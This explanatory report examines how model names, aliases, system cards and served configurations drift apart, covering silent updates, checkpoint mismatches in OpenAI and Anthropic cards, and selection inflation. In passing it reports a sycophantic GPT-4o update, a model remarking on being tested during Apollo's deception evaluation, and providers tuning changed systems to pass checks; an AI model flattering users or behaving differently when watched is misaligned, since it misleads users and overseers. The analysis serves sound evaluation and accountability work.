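# From Evaluated Model to Served Model: How Model Names, System Cards and Deployed Systems Drift Apart

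## What is evaluated, what is served and what should connect them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, a file of often many billions of numbers. Most users never have this file and instead use the model over the internet, through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The company that developed the model, its provider, usually runs it. Before release, the provider tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and publishes the results in a system card, a report that can exceed two hundred pages. Users then request the model by name and assume that the card describes the system that responds.

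In everyday use, the word "model" can mean several different things. A snapshot, or checkpoint, is one fixed set of weights saved during or after training. The served system is everything that produces the answer a user gets, including the weights. The model identifier is the name or string by which a user or program requests a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. A single snapshot therefore has two identifiers and two served systems, and the card notes throughout which of the two Anthropic tested.

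*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The reviewers, though specialists, could not tell whether "AI model" in that argument meant only the language model or also the program around it, its long-term memory, its tools and its guardrails.

### From the typed name to the answer

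A question sent to a large provider can pass through all of the following steps, though the order varies and providers publish only parts of the process.

1. The provider's front end looks up the name. If the name is a pinned identifier, the provider says it will always mean the same snapshot. If it is an alias, the provider may point it at another snapshot next month.
2. A router may choose which of several models answers, and which machines do the work.
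3. A chatbot puts a system prompt in front of the user's words: standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Some of the safety can live here. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its claude.ai website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A programmer who calls a model through the API typically writes a different system prompt, or none.
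4. Retrieval may add passages from the web or from a company's documents, and the system may give the model tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code.
5. A safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens for misuse, may block the request. A block can change which model answers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request the user gets a response from an older model, Opus 4.8, and for biology from Opus 5.
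6. The weights run, at some numerical precision, on some hardware, under some serving software. Settings govern how much computation the model spends before it answers and how much chance enters its choice of words.
7. Classifiers may screen the answer too. The reply then goes back with a field that names a model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that this field is only the provider's assertion, since no public mechanism ties it to the weights, prompt and filters that actually ran.

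A configuration is one particular state of all this. A business that builds on the API adds more layers, and *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) counts permissions, memory, workflow and operating context as parts of the "configured system" that a deployment decision is about. The same weights pose a different risk in a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and the risk changes again if the company's server rejects refunds over a limit regardless of what the model writes.

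### Why a finding can stick to a file

In software security, auditors can use a hash to identify the system they tested. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file gives, for practical purposes, a different string. Someone who audits a camera's firmware records its hash next to the findings. Anyone who later has the firmware from such a camera can compute its hash and check whether the findings concern the same file, without relying on the manufacturer.

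A package registry ties a name and version number, such as 1.4.2, to one published package, and a lockfile pins the exact version of everything a program depends on. Reproducible builds connect the source code that people read to the file that machines run. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. An auditor can then read the source, build it, and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the shipped file.

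*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) draws the contrast with hosted AI and distinguishes references that are stable by construction from those that are stable because people keep their commitments. In Git, the version-tracking system, a commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, so it cannot come to refer to something else. Social and contractual commitments keep a DOI, the permanent identifier of a journal article, stable. A Git branch is designed to move so that it follows the latest work.

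On that scale, an alias is a branch and a pinned model identifier is roughly a DOI, because it directs a request to a service that can change while the identifier stays the same. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier will stay fixed for as long as the identifier is in use. The same page says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. The promise is useful, but it covers only the weights. Users can't verify it with a hash because they never receive the weights, and a hash of the weights would in any case leave out most of the list above, which the provider assembles for each request.

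Other software has the same problem. The best-known catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), dates from 1999, when, according to TechTarget, nearly all enterprise software ran on customers' own premises. A CVE record lists the affected versions so that administrators know what to patch. Cloud services fit this format awkwardly because the provider can fix a flaw without customers patching anything. Google Cloud now issues CVE records for critical flaws in its services even in those cases, and SecurityWeek reports that it tags them to show that customers need take no action. This works for a flaw, which the provider repairs once for everybody, but much less well for a favourable test result, because people want to keep relying on the result after the test is over.

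### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis turn the problem into three definitions. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be a set of identifiers and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of configurations that matter for some class of claims. A *resolution* is a mapping

$$r: \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$$

from identifiers to configurations, where $\bot$ means that the name leads nowhere. A hosted service may answer differently depending on the time, the user, the region or the type of account, so they write $r(i;c)$ for the configuration that identifier $i$ reaches in context $c$.

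A resolution $r$ is *stable* for $i$ over a set of contexts $C$, written $\mathrm{stable}(r,i,C)$, if $r(i;c)$ is the same configuration for every $c$ in $C$. Stability depends on $C$, so a name can be stable for one week but unstable over a year, or stable in one country but unstable across two.

A claim about the system called $i$, meant for use in $C$, is *bound* if $\mathrm{stable}(r,i,C)$ holds and $r(i) \neq \bot$. If either condition fails, the claim is *unbound*. The second condition excludes names that resolve to nothing in every context, which would otherwise count as stable.

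An invented case shows how a correct evaluation can be unbound. On 1 March an auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model called M, and M refuses 980. The scoring is careful, and 98% is the right figure for the configuration that answered, $s_1$. On 10 March the provider loosens a safeguard classifier that had been blocking chemistry homework. The name stays M, but now

$$r(\text{M}; \text{1 March}) = s_1, \qquad r(\text{M}; \text{10 March}) = s_2.$$

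If the auditor reported a 98% refusal rate as a fact about M for all of March, the claim is unbound, even though nobody made a mistake. A second team that measures 91% on 12 March cannot tell from the name whether the audit was wrong, the team's method differs from the auditor's, or the system changed. Even a second measurement of 98% would not show that the system was unchanged, since two configurations can refuse the same share of requests without refusing the same ones. A claim of 98% for 1 March only would be bound if the configuration did not change that day, but it would be of little use.

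"Model M has property P" contains two assertions. The substantive assertion is that some configuration had property P when the evaluators tested it. The referential assertion is that people who use the name M reach that same configuration. More testing during the evaluation strengthens only the substantive assertion.

The definitions leave room for argument about how different two configurations must be before they count as separate. Ristea and Mavroudis say "materially different", and include any component that may affect the behaviour under evaluation, so the answer depends on the claim. A new biology filter matters to a claim about weapons but probably not to one about arithmetic. This dependence also makes instability hard to measure from outside. Ristea and Mavroudis found that the tag OpenAI attached to mark its backend configuration took dozens to hundreds of values under each model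 name they checked, but a count of tags cannot show how many of the differences were material.

The other difficulty is that the formal condition only has to be true, whereas their prose requires a procedure by which a later party can recover the configuration. A provider that never changed its system would meet the formal condition, but outsiders would have only its word for that. The useful reading is the stronger one, in which a binding is a link that lets a later party establish which configuration a claim is about.

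### Silent updates and the chain of custody

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users see, without corresponding public disclosure. For scoring, they also require the disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and an effective date. A provider that announces "recent improvements to our safety filters" has disclosed a change, but readers can't tell which test results came before it.

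They sort changes after release into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights or their numerical form, through further training, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) or quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision to save cost). System-layer changes keep the same weights but alter the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing, the computation allowed per answer, or the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, and switches from one model to another during a session. They argue that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, while many changes happen at the system layer.

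A silent update and an unstable name are different faults. If a provider moves an alias to a new snapshot and publishes the date, the name is unstable across that date, but the update is not silent, and a careful reader can still match old results to the old snapshot. A name can also be unstable without any update, if two users get different configurations at the same time.

A chain of custody would repair the link. This is a checkable series of connections from an evaluation result to the system that answers users. Abraham and Bucknall look for a connection between the identifier the API returns, the snapshot that the safety report evaluated, and the content policy that governed that snapshot. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers can call "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not specify which dated snapshot produced the results. None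 of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined had a complete chain.

### Maintenance, context and substitution

Most breaks in the link between evaluated and served models probably come from routine maintenance. Providers retrain models, patch filters, move work between machines and roll out new versions in stages. Ristea and Mavroudis treat this as the baseline case, without implying deception or negligence. Such changes can still matter a good deal. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

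With context-dependent serving, one model name can refer to several different systems at the same time, even if none of them changes. A provider may run an A/B test, apply a stricter filter in one jurisdiction, or give some accounts a different policy. Another company that hosts the model may run it at lower precision under the same name.

A host may also substitute a model deliberately, charging for one and serving a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis add a subtler variant, the concealed update, in which the provider changes the configuration, continues to treat it as the same system, and tunes it to give the old answers to questions a checker is likely to ask. The motive doesn't affect the status of a claim, since in all these cases the name no longer guarantees that the result applies to the system being served. But it matters a lot for detection, because repeated questioning will eventually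 reveal an honest change, while a provider that has prepared for the questions can pass them. Ruling that out takes something like attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about what it loaded.

### Who relies on the link

Without a verified link between a model's name and the build that was served, researchers have trouble repeating results, and some now say so in their papers. *DatalogBench* (2026), a test of how well models write programs in the logic language Datalog, attributes its agent results to a provider and a requested name, "not to a verified build". *CertClaim* (2026) likewise cautions that citing a model card identifies a release but does not establish what was served by a gateway, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), a benchmark of how consistently models answer questions about documents, uses a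 hash to identify the exact documents, but identifies its ten hosted configurations only by provider and name. The labels on two local models could also come to refer to different versions, and the original copies were gone by the time of a later run. The researchers obtained the models again and checked that they answered alike, which the paper reports as equivalent behaviour, not identical weights.

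Evaluators, as well as providers, can change a model's result. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a chess variant in which the opponent can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and scored the model's stated probabilities about which piece held it. Under the original test set-up, the model's squared-error score was 0.053 worse than that of a uniform guess. Joshi then ran the original set-up and a rebuilt one back to back on the same day, under the same identifier, and the rebuilt one lowered the error by 0.043 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.067). Six parts of the set-up changed together, so the experiment cannot isolate which was responsible, and Joshi states that it does not demonstrate a change at Google's end. A mismatch between two studies is therefore weak evidence of a silent update until someone has compared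 the test programs. Joshi proposes that every such claim state the identifier, the serving period, the measuring instrument and the inference configuration.

Auditors often certify a system before its release, so they need to know whether the released system is the one they tested, and when it stops being so. Ristea and Mavroudis observe that auditors who lack this information must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every interaction as possibly with an uncertified system. Businesses that deploy a model have the same problem on a smaller scale. Srivastava proposes recording, with each piece of evidence, the configuration it came from, an expiry date and the components it depends on, so that a new system prompt invalidates only the results that depended on the old one. Nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

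Regulators depend on the link between the evaluated model and the served model even when they run no tests. In Ristea and Mavroudis's reading, the European Union's AI Act assumes that an audit stays informative until somebody declares a change. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

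## Which version of the model the system card describes

The test results in a system card usually come from several versions of a model, even though the card looks like a report on just one. The developer saves snapshots during training and tests many of them, trains special variants for testing, and gives outside experts access to early versions. The version that users get may have undergone only some of the tests reported under its name.

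How much this matters depends on what the number is for. A developer who wants to rule out that a model can help build a weapon needs an upper bound on the model's ability. A task that the model completes gives only a lower bound, since the model can do at least that much. A business that wants to know how often a chatbot gives its users bad advice needs an estimate of that rate, which neither bound provides.

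### How a card's numbers come about

A model is first pretrained on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then post-trained into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Post-training can continue until shortly before release, so results from an earlier snapshot are estimates for the released model, with an error of unknown size. They probably tend to underestimate its ability, because later training usually adds skill, but they can overestimate it if later training teaches the model to refuse.

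Refusals make dangerous abilities hard to measure, because a model that declines a virology question scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Developers therefore train "helpful-only" variants without the refusals. OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which covers two models released in April 2025, gives results for both the helpful-only versions and the launch candidates. On long questions about biological threats, the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category, while the launch candidates refused every operational planning step. A helpful-only score estimates what someone could get from a model after bypassing its refusals, but it is a lower bound on ability because better prompts or tools might draw out more.

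Another method is to count refusals as correct answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's flagship model scores 63.33% on a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, or 90.00% with refusals and partial answers counted as successes. That means 38 answers were right, 16 were refusals or partial answers, and 6 were wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own biology tests on Astra, leaves out refused questions, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's threshold for concern is 80%, so the same answers fall below or above it depending on the scoring. OpenAI used the 90% figure, the most cautious of the three.

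Helpful-only variants do not always score higher than the ordinary version. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations change a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

Testers can also switch the safeguard classifiers on or off. If the classifiers only block, the rate of harmful answers with them off is an upper bound on the rate users would see for the same requests. The rate with them on is closer to what users would see.

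Results also depend on reasoning effort. Developers often report ability at the maximum setting and treat the result as a ceiling, but settings they didn't try could score higher, and sometimes a lower setting does. Anthropic had to correct its card for Claude Fable 5 because the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "high" effort rather than "max".

The harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, can make a weak model look strong or a strong model look weak. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) summarises tests by METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI. With a simple harness, o1 did worse than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the harness, among other things by having o1 choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 outperformed the best public model tested with the simple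 harness and roughly matched people who had two hours per task. METR still attributed about 70% of the remaining failures to likely spurious causes, such as misused tools, and did not consider the result a good upper bound on o1's abilities.

Outside testers normally work with earlier checkpoints and are short of time. METR had an earlier checkpoint of o1, and it had 15 days with earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. Apollo Research, which looks for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, because the testing period was so short and the model so often remarked on being tested. For the image tests of o3, OpenAI gave testers several checkpoints over the testing period and pooled the ratings, so the published score does not describe any single checkpoint.

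### From o1 to Llama 4

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with a system card whose results for dangerous abilities came from an earlier version of the model. The card disclosed this in one sentence, describing the tested version as "near-final". o1 solved 13% of both college-level and professional hacking challenges, while its predecessor, o1-preview, solved 25% and 16% respectively. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview following instructions better.

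Readers wondered why the new model did worse than the old one. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that these tests used a checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the released o1, and that they were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to showcase its abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that certifying safety requires an upper bound on what the model can do. He was right about this, because testing a weaker checkpoint makes the released model look safer. But he overlooked the "near-final" sentence and wrongly assumed that the refusal tests had also used the old checkpoint and that METR had tested the final model. He made these mistakes despite going through the card section by section, which suggests that the card did not make clear which version each test used.

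On 19 December OpenAI added a section naming two checkpoints. The refusal and other safety tests had used the 5 December release, while the dangerous-ability tests and outside red teaming (attempts by experts to make the model misbehave) had used the near-final version. Between the two versions, OpenAI had improved formatting and instruction following, and it had blamed weakness in these areas for the hacking scores.

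The revision left one inconsistency. It says the tests of o1's written reasoning were run on the release checkpoint, but its description of the main test, a search for deception in about 100,000 answers, still attributes the answers to o1-preview. OpenAI was already serving an improved o1 by the time of the revision. A footnote says this version launched on 17 December and that the card does not cover it.

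The next card, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* from January 2025, was clearer. It names both a near-final and a launched checkpoint and reports using the near-final one only for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants.

The name o3 covered more than one version before the model launched. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In between, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), an early version tuned for web browsing powered deep research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long online investigations. Readers therefore can't apply a score announced for "o3" that winter to the April release without knowing which version was tested.

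Older models' scores can also change between system cards. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, o1 has an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 20% in its own card, but 47% and 16% in the o3 card. OpenAI says its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models, which may explain the difference, but a change in the test would also explain it.

In 2025, Meta faced the more serious accusation that it had published Llama 4 benchmark results from an internal version and released a different one. Meta denied artificially boosting the scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, recalls that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. The alleged swap made Llama 4 look better, whereas o1 looked safer because the tested version was weaker than the product.

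### Two current approaches

Recent cards spell out more of these choices. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that results come from the final snapshots unless the text specifies otherwise. As with their 5.1 successors, the two names refer to one set of weights, and Anthropic chooses for each test whether to run Mythos, to show the underlying ability, or Fable, to show what the public gets. The choice matters a lot in cybersecurity, where Fable's classifiers send requests to the older Opus 4.8, and Fable scores about as well as that model.

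The main exception to the default is in biology, where the automated tests on known weapons, the expert red teaming, and the trials of how much the model helps people plan an attack all used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic did not directly compare this snapshot with the final Mythos 5, but expects their dangerous abilities to be "broadly similar". The automated tests on novel weapons used the final model, as did an exercise in which six biologists devised defences against a crop disease.

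OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports safety tests run at the lowest reasoning effort, which resembles most ChatGPT use, and ability tests run at the highest. OpenAI ran the main tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards, on prompts taken from cases that earlier models had handled badly. The low effort makes the results more typical of ordinary use, but the missing safeguards and hard prompts make them look worse than ordinary use. OpenAI warns against reading the error rates as real-world rates.

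In simulated conversations about self-harm, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on live traffic. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. Paying users also got a slider for choosing higher effort settings, which the safety tests did not cover.

OpenAI calls the maximum-effort results an upper bound in the card's introduction and a lower bound in the chapter on dangerous abilities. Both descriptions are defensible, because the results are meant to be the highest among the settings tried, and someone with better tools might still get higher ones. But anyone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release has to treat the results as a lower bound.

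The August card also covers only the August versions of Sol and the smaller model, Luna. People using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still had the July versions under the same names. To apply a score to a particular product, a reader needs to know which weights and which setting produced it. Anthropic's default makes the weights easier to identify, while OpenAI's does this for the setting.

### Astra's launch figures

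Launch announcements are less stable than cards. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, benchmark scores in its blog post changed within hours. Forlini compared archived copies of the post:

| Score | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
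| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact checkpoint, harness and run. That could explain some of the table, but it explains the hallucination rates less convincingly. Those fell by similar amounts for both models and then returned exactly to their earlier values, which looks more like a change in the test or its grading. Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and OpenAI was considering changing the figure back to 5.5%. Some of the changes raised competitors' scores, with two Anthropic models gaining between one and two points on a healthcare test.

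Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and wanted companies to report what had changed about the test each time. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They pointed out that the Astra card omits even the number of questions in the hallucination test, which outsiders need to work out how much random variation to expect.

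The biggest gap came from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's draft for the press gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and the live post gave it as 99.99%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with its standard one. The gap was smaller for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The adapted harness comes closer to the limit of what the model can do. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models because they all get the same tools. ChatGPT users have neither harness, so they can't infer from either score how well the model will work for them.

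### Picking the best of five snapshots

OpenAI noted in its post that each score was the highest achieved at any effort level. Reporting the highest of several scores raises the result even when the candidates are equally good, as does testing several snapshots and releasing the one that scores best.

Suppose that a developer has five snapshots, each of which would refuse 90% of harmful requests in the long run. Each measured score carries random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what a test of 225 requests would give. The measured scores are

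$$X_i = 90 + 2Z_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,5,$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the largest of five such draws is

$$E[\max_i Z_i] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 5z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^4\,dz \approx 1.163,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $z$. The expected score of the winner is therefore

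$$E[\max_i X_i] = 90 + 2 \times 1.163 \approx 92.3.$$

The card would overstate the refusal rate by about 2.3 points, making the failure rate look like 7.7% instead of 10%. The overstatement would be 1.1 points with two snapshots and 3.1 with ten. A fresh test of the selected snapshot would give 90% on average, so an outsider who repeats the test and finds a drop of 2 points could be seeing this effect without any silent update.

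The effect is smaller when the snapshots differ in quality, because the highest score then partly reflects a better snapshot. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected inflation falls to about 1.6 points. Errors that all the snapshots share, such as those from an unusually easy set of questions, don't add to the selection effect because they don't favour any one snapshot.

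Picking the highest score is cautious when testing for dangerous abilities, as with OpenAI's protein test, but for refusals and honesty it makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic writes that it evaluates multiple snapshots and weighs the release candidates together with trends during training. Looking at trends gives some protection against a single lucky score, but readers would need to know the number of candidates to judge how much picking the highest score affects the results.

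A harder problem arises when developers use test results to steer training, because the model may learn to pass those specific tests. The obvious remedy is to use new tests that were not part of that process. OpenAI built some of Astra's alignment tests after training had finished. For one set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, it drew half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

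### Missing and revised cards

Some products have no card of their own. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) complained that Pro had no public safety tests, even though it was probably the best model in the world for several risky tasks. They had noticed the problem with an earlier version, GPT-5.2 Pro, after they accidentally spent $6,000 running it on a biology benchmark and it scored surprisingly high.

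Commenters replied that Pro is probably the same model with an added program that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best. On this view, if the underlying model is safe to release even with a malicious harness, Pro is safe too. Mahajan and the co-author accepted that Pro was probably not a separate model and corrected the post, but still argued that evaluators should test the strongest available system.

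OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 gives them some support. It treated the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for the Pro version's and did not rerun those tests. But it ran the biology tests on Pro, because the ordinary model was already near the threshold and the extra computation could raise the scores. In METR's tests, o1 improved a great deal once the harness let it choose among several options, which is another reason not to assume that tests of the plain model show the most it can do.

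A system card may change after publication. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card two days after release, partly because the system had changed. The safeguard against using Fable to develop competing frontier models now passed such requests to an Opus model, and Anthropic updated the card's descriptions of it. The same revision changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Readers of the original could have thought those scores came from the model without its safeguards.

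The Astra card's change log has six entries for September 2026 alone. In one, OpenAI reports that it replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health test, because a misconfiguration had affected the earlier run. The entry does not give the old scores, so readers need a saved copy of the earlier card to see how much they changed.

OpenAI added a section on monitoring the model's reasoning to the o3 card in April 2026, a year after the model's release. One sentence in that section names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the model being assessed, although the results that follow are for o3. The online copy also gives a publication date of 1 March 2024, more than a year before o3 came out. Anyone who cites a card should record the date they read it and preferably keep a copy.

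### When an earlier snapshot is good enough

One reason to test earlier snapshots is that trials with human participants take time. A rule that only the final snapshot counts would delay releases or squeeze the trials into a few days, as happened to Apollo with Astra. Defenders can also argue that late changes are small, and that a test meant to set an upper limit on danger does not need the final snapshot. If a helpful-only version cannot do something dangerous, a version with refusals and slightly more training probably can't either.

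This holds when the earlier snapshot scores far below the level of concern and late training has not changed the relevant ability. o1 had some room below the threshold, but late training had improved its instruction following, which affected the hacking scores. OpenAI had already rated o1-preview low risk in cybersecurity with scores of 25% and 16%, so o1 could have nearly doubled its college-level score without necessarily changing category. The rating was therefore probably sound, although the published 13% was a poor guide to what the released o1 could do.

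The Fable 5 biology tests are harder to defend on these grounds. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. The red teaming and the attack-planning trials, both run on the earlier snapshot, are also relevant to that threshold. A small gain in capability after that snapshot could matter to the judgement, and Anthropic did not measure the difference between the snapshots. It could do so with fairly little effort by running the automated tests on both and publishing the two sets of scores, even if repeating the human trials would take too long. OpenAI came close to this for o3 by testing intermediate checkpoints and then running automated tests on the launch candidates.

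The defence is much weaker for behaviour than for ability. Late training can change how readily a model refuses, flatters or misleads, as the GPT-4o update did. Tests on an early snapshot can reveal such a problem, but only tests on the released version can show whether the developer has fixed it.

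## Model names, aliases and version numbers

A system card can identify its snapshot exactly and still mislead a user whose request goes to a different snapshot. The model name in the request determines which snapshot receives it, and providers use several kinds of names that look similar.

In a chat app, people choose a product name from a menu or accept the default, and the name may reveal little about which model is answering. When DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, launched its V4 Pro model in August, it told app users to look for "Expert Mode". Abraham and Bucknall examined seven providers with chatbots, and none disclosed which dated snapshot was answering.

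A program has to be more specific and send a model identifier, such as gpt-5.6. According to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol*, this identifier is an alias for the snapshot gpt-5.6-sol.

Users cannot tell from a model name alone whether it always refers to the same version, so they have to know each provider's rules. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but its claude-sonnet-4-6 is pinned to one version. The name deepseek-v4-flash contains a version number, yet DeepSeek used it for three different versions in under five months.

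### The written rules of four providers

OpenAI offers snapshots so that developers can lock in one version for consistent behaviour. Its older snapshots have dates in their names, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but the newer gpt-5.6-sol does not. It is the only entry in a list that OpenAI says covers both snapshots and aliases, so the list doesn't show which it is. Elsewhere on the page OpenAI calls it the default snapshot, so it is presumably pinned.

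OpenAI's *Changelog* describes some alias updates more precisely than others. In January 2026 OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini, an alias for a voice model, at a snapshot from December 2025, and gave the dated name of the old snapshot for anyone who still needed it. OpenAI also updated chat-latest, an alias that follows the newest model in ChatGPT, in June, August, October and November 2026, but those entries give a date and no snapshot name. A researcher who used chat-latest in September can therefore learn that the model has changed since, but can't identify the old or new snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall's scoring definition requires a named version as well as a date, so on the changelog alone these updates would still count as silent.

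OpenAI used to be more precise about which snapshot an alias pointed to. A forum post, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), copies a table in which OpenAI named the snapshot behind gpt-3.5-turbo, the snapshot that would replace it, and the date of the switch, about five weeks in advance.

Anthropic has the clearest rule. Since its Claude 4.6 generation, every identifier has been pinned to one snapshot, even though it contains no date, and an updated version gets a new identifier. Anthropic calls the belief that these names follow the latest version a common misconception. The mistake is understandable because the short names of earlier models are aliases, so claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic's *Models overview* stated in 2025 that an alias typically moved to a new snapshot within a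 week of its release. A result obtained through the alias during that week could come from the old or the new snapshot.

Google divides the names in its Gemini API into stable, preview, latest and experimental. Stable models "usually don't change", which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's. Google switches a name ending in "latest" to each new release, which may be a preview or experimental model, after two weeks' notice by email. Google Cloud, the company's other platform for developers, promises that its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model. A programmer who moves between the two platforms therefore gets a different rule for what looks like the same kind of name.

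The model behind each of DeepSeek's main API names can change. DeepSeek's *Change Log* tells programmers to keep using deepseek-flash "to access the latest model", and lists no dated name that would let them stay on an older one. On 17 October 2026 DeepSeek changed the model behind deepseek-flash, and the score it reported on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 36.8 to 42.6. DeepSeek does name and date each new version, which OpenAI does not do for chat-latest.

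| Provider | Names meant to stay fixed | Names meant to move | How users learn of a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Snapshots, with or without a date | Aliases such as gpt-5.6 and chat-latest | Changelog, sometimes without the snapshot's name |
| Anthropic | Dated names up to Claude 4.5, all names from 4.6 | Short names of models before 4.6 | New snapshot release; alias follows, typically within a week (2025 rule) |
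| Google | Stable names, "usually" | Names ending in "latest" | Email two weeks ahead |
| DeepSeek | None in its change log | deepseek-flash, formerly deepseek-chat | Dated log entry with the version's name |

### When a provider retires a model

A pinned model name stops working when the provider retires the model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialised variants such as chat models, but may give only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. The snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release, and anyone still using it will have to switch to another model.

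After a model is retired, what the provider does with its name affects whether old test results can be checked. OpenAI normally switches the name off. In the notation of Ristea and Mavroudis, the name then resolves to $\bot$, so the old claim is unbound, and anyone who tries to check it gets an error and knows why. If the provider instead sends requests to a successor, the name resolves to a new configuration and programs that use it keep running. This is convenient for businesses, but an auditor may repeat a test on the wrong model without noticing.

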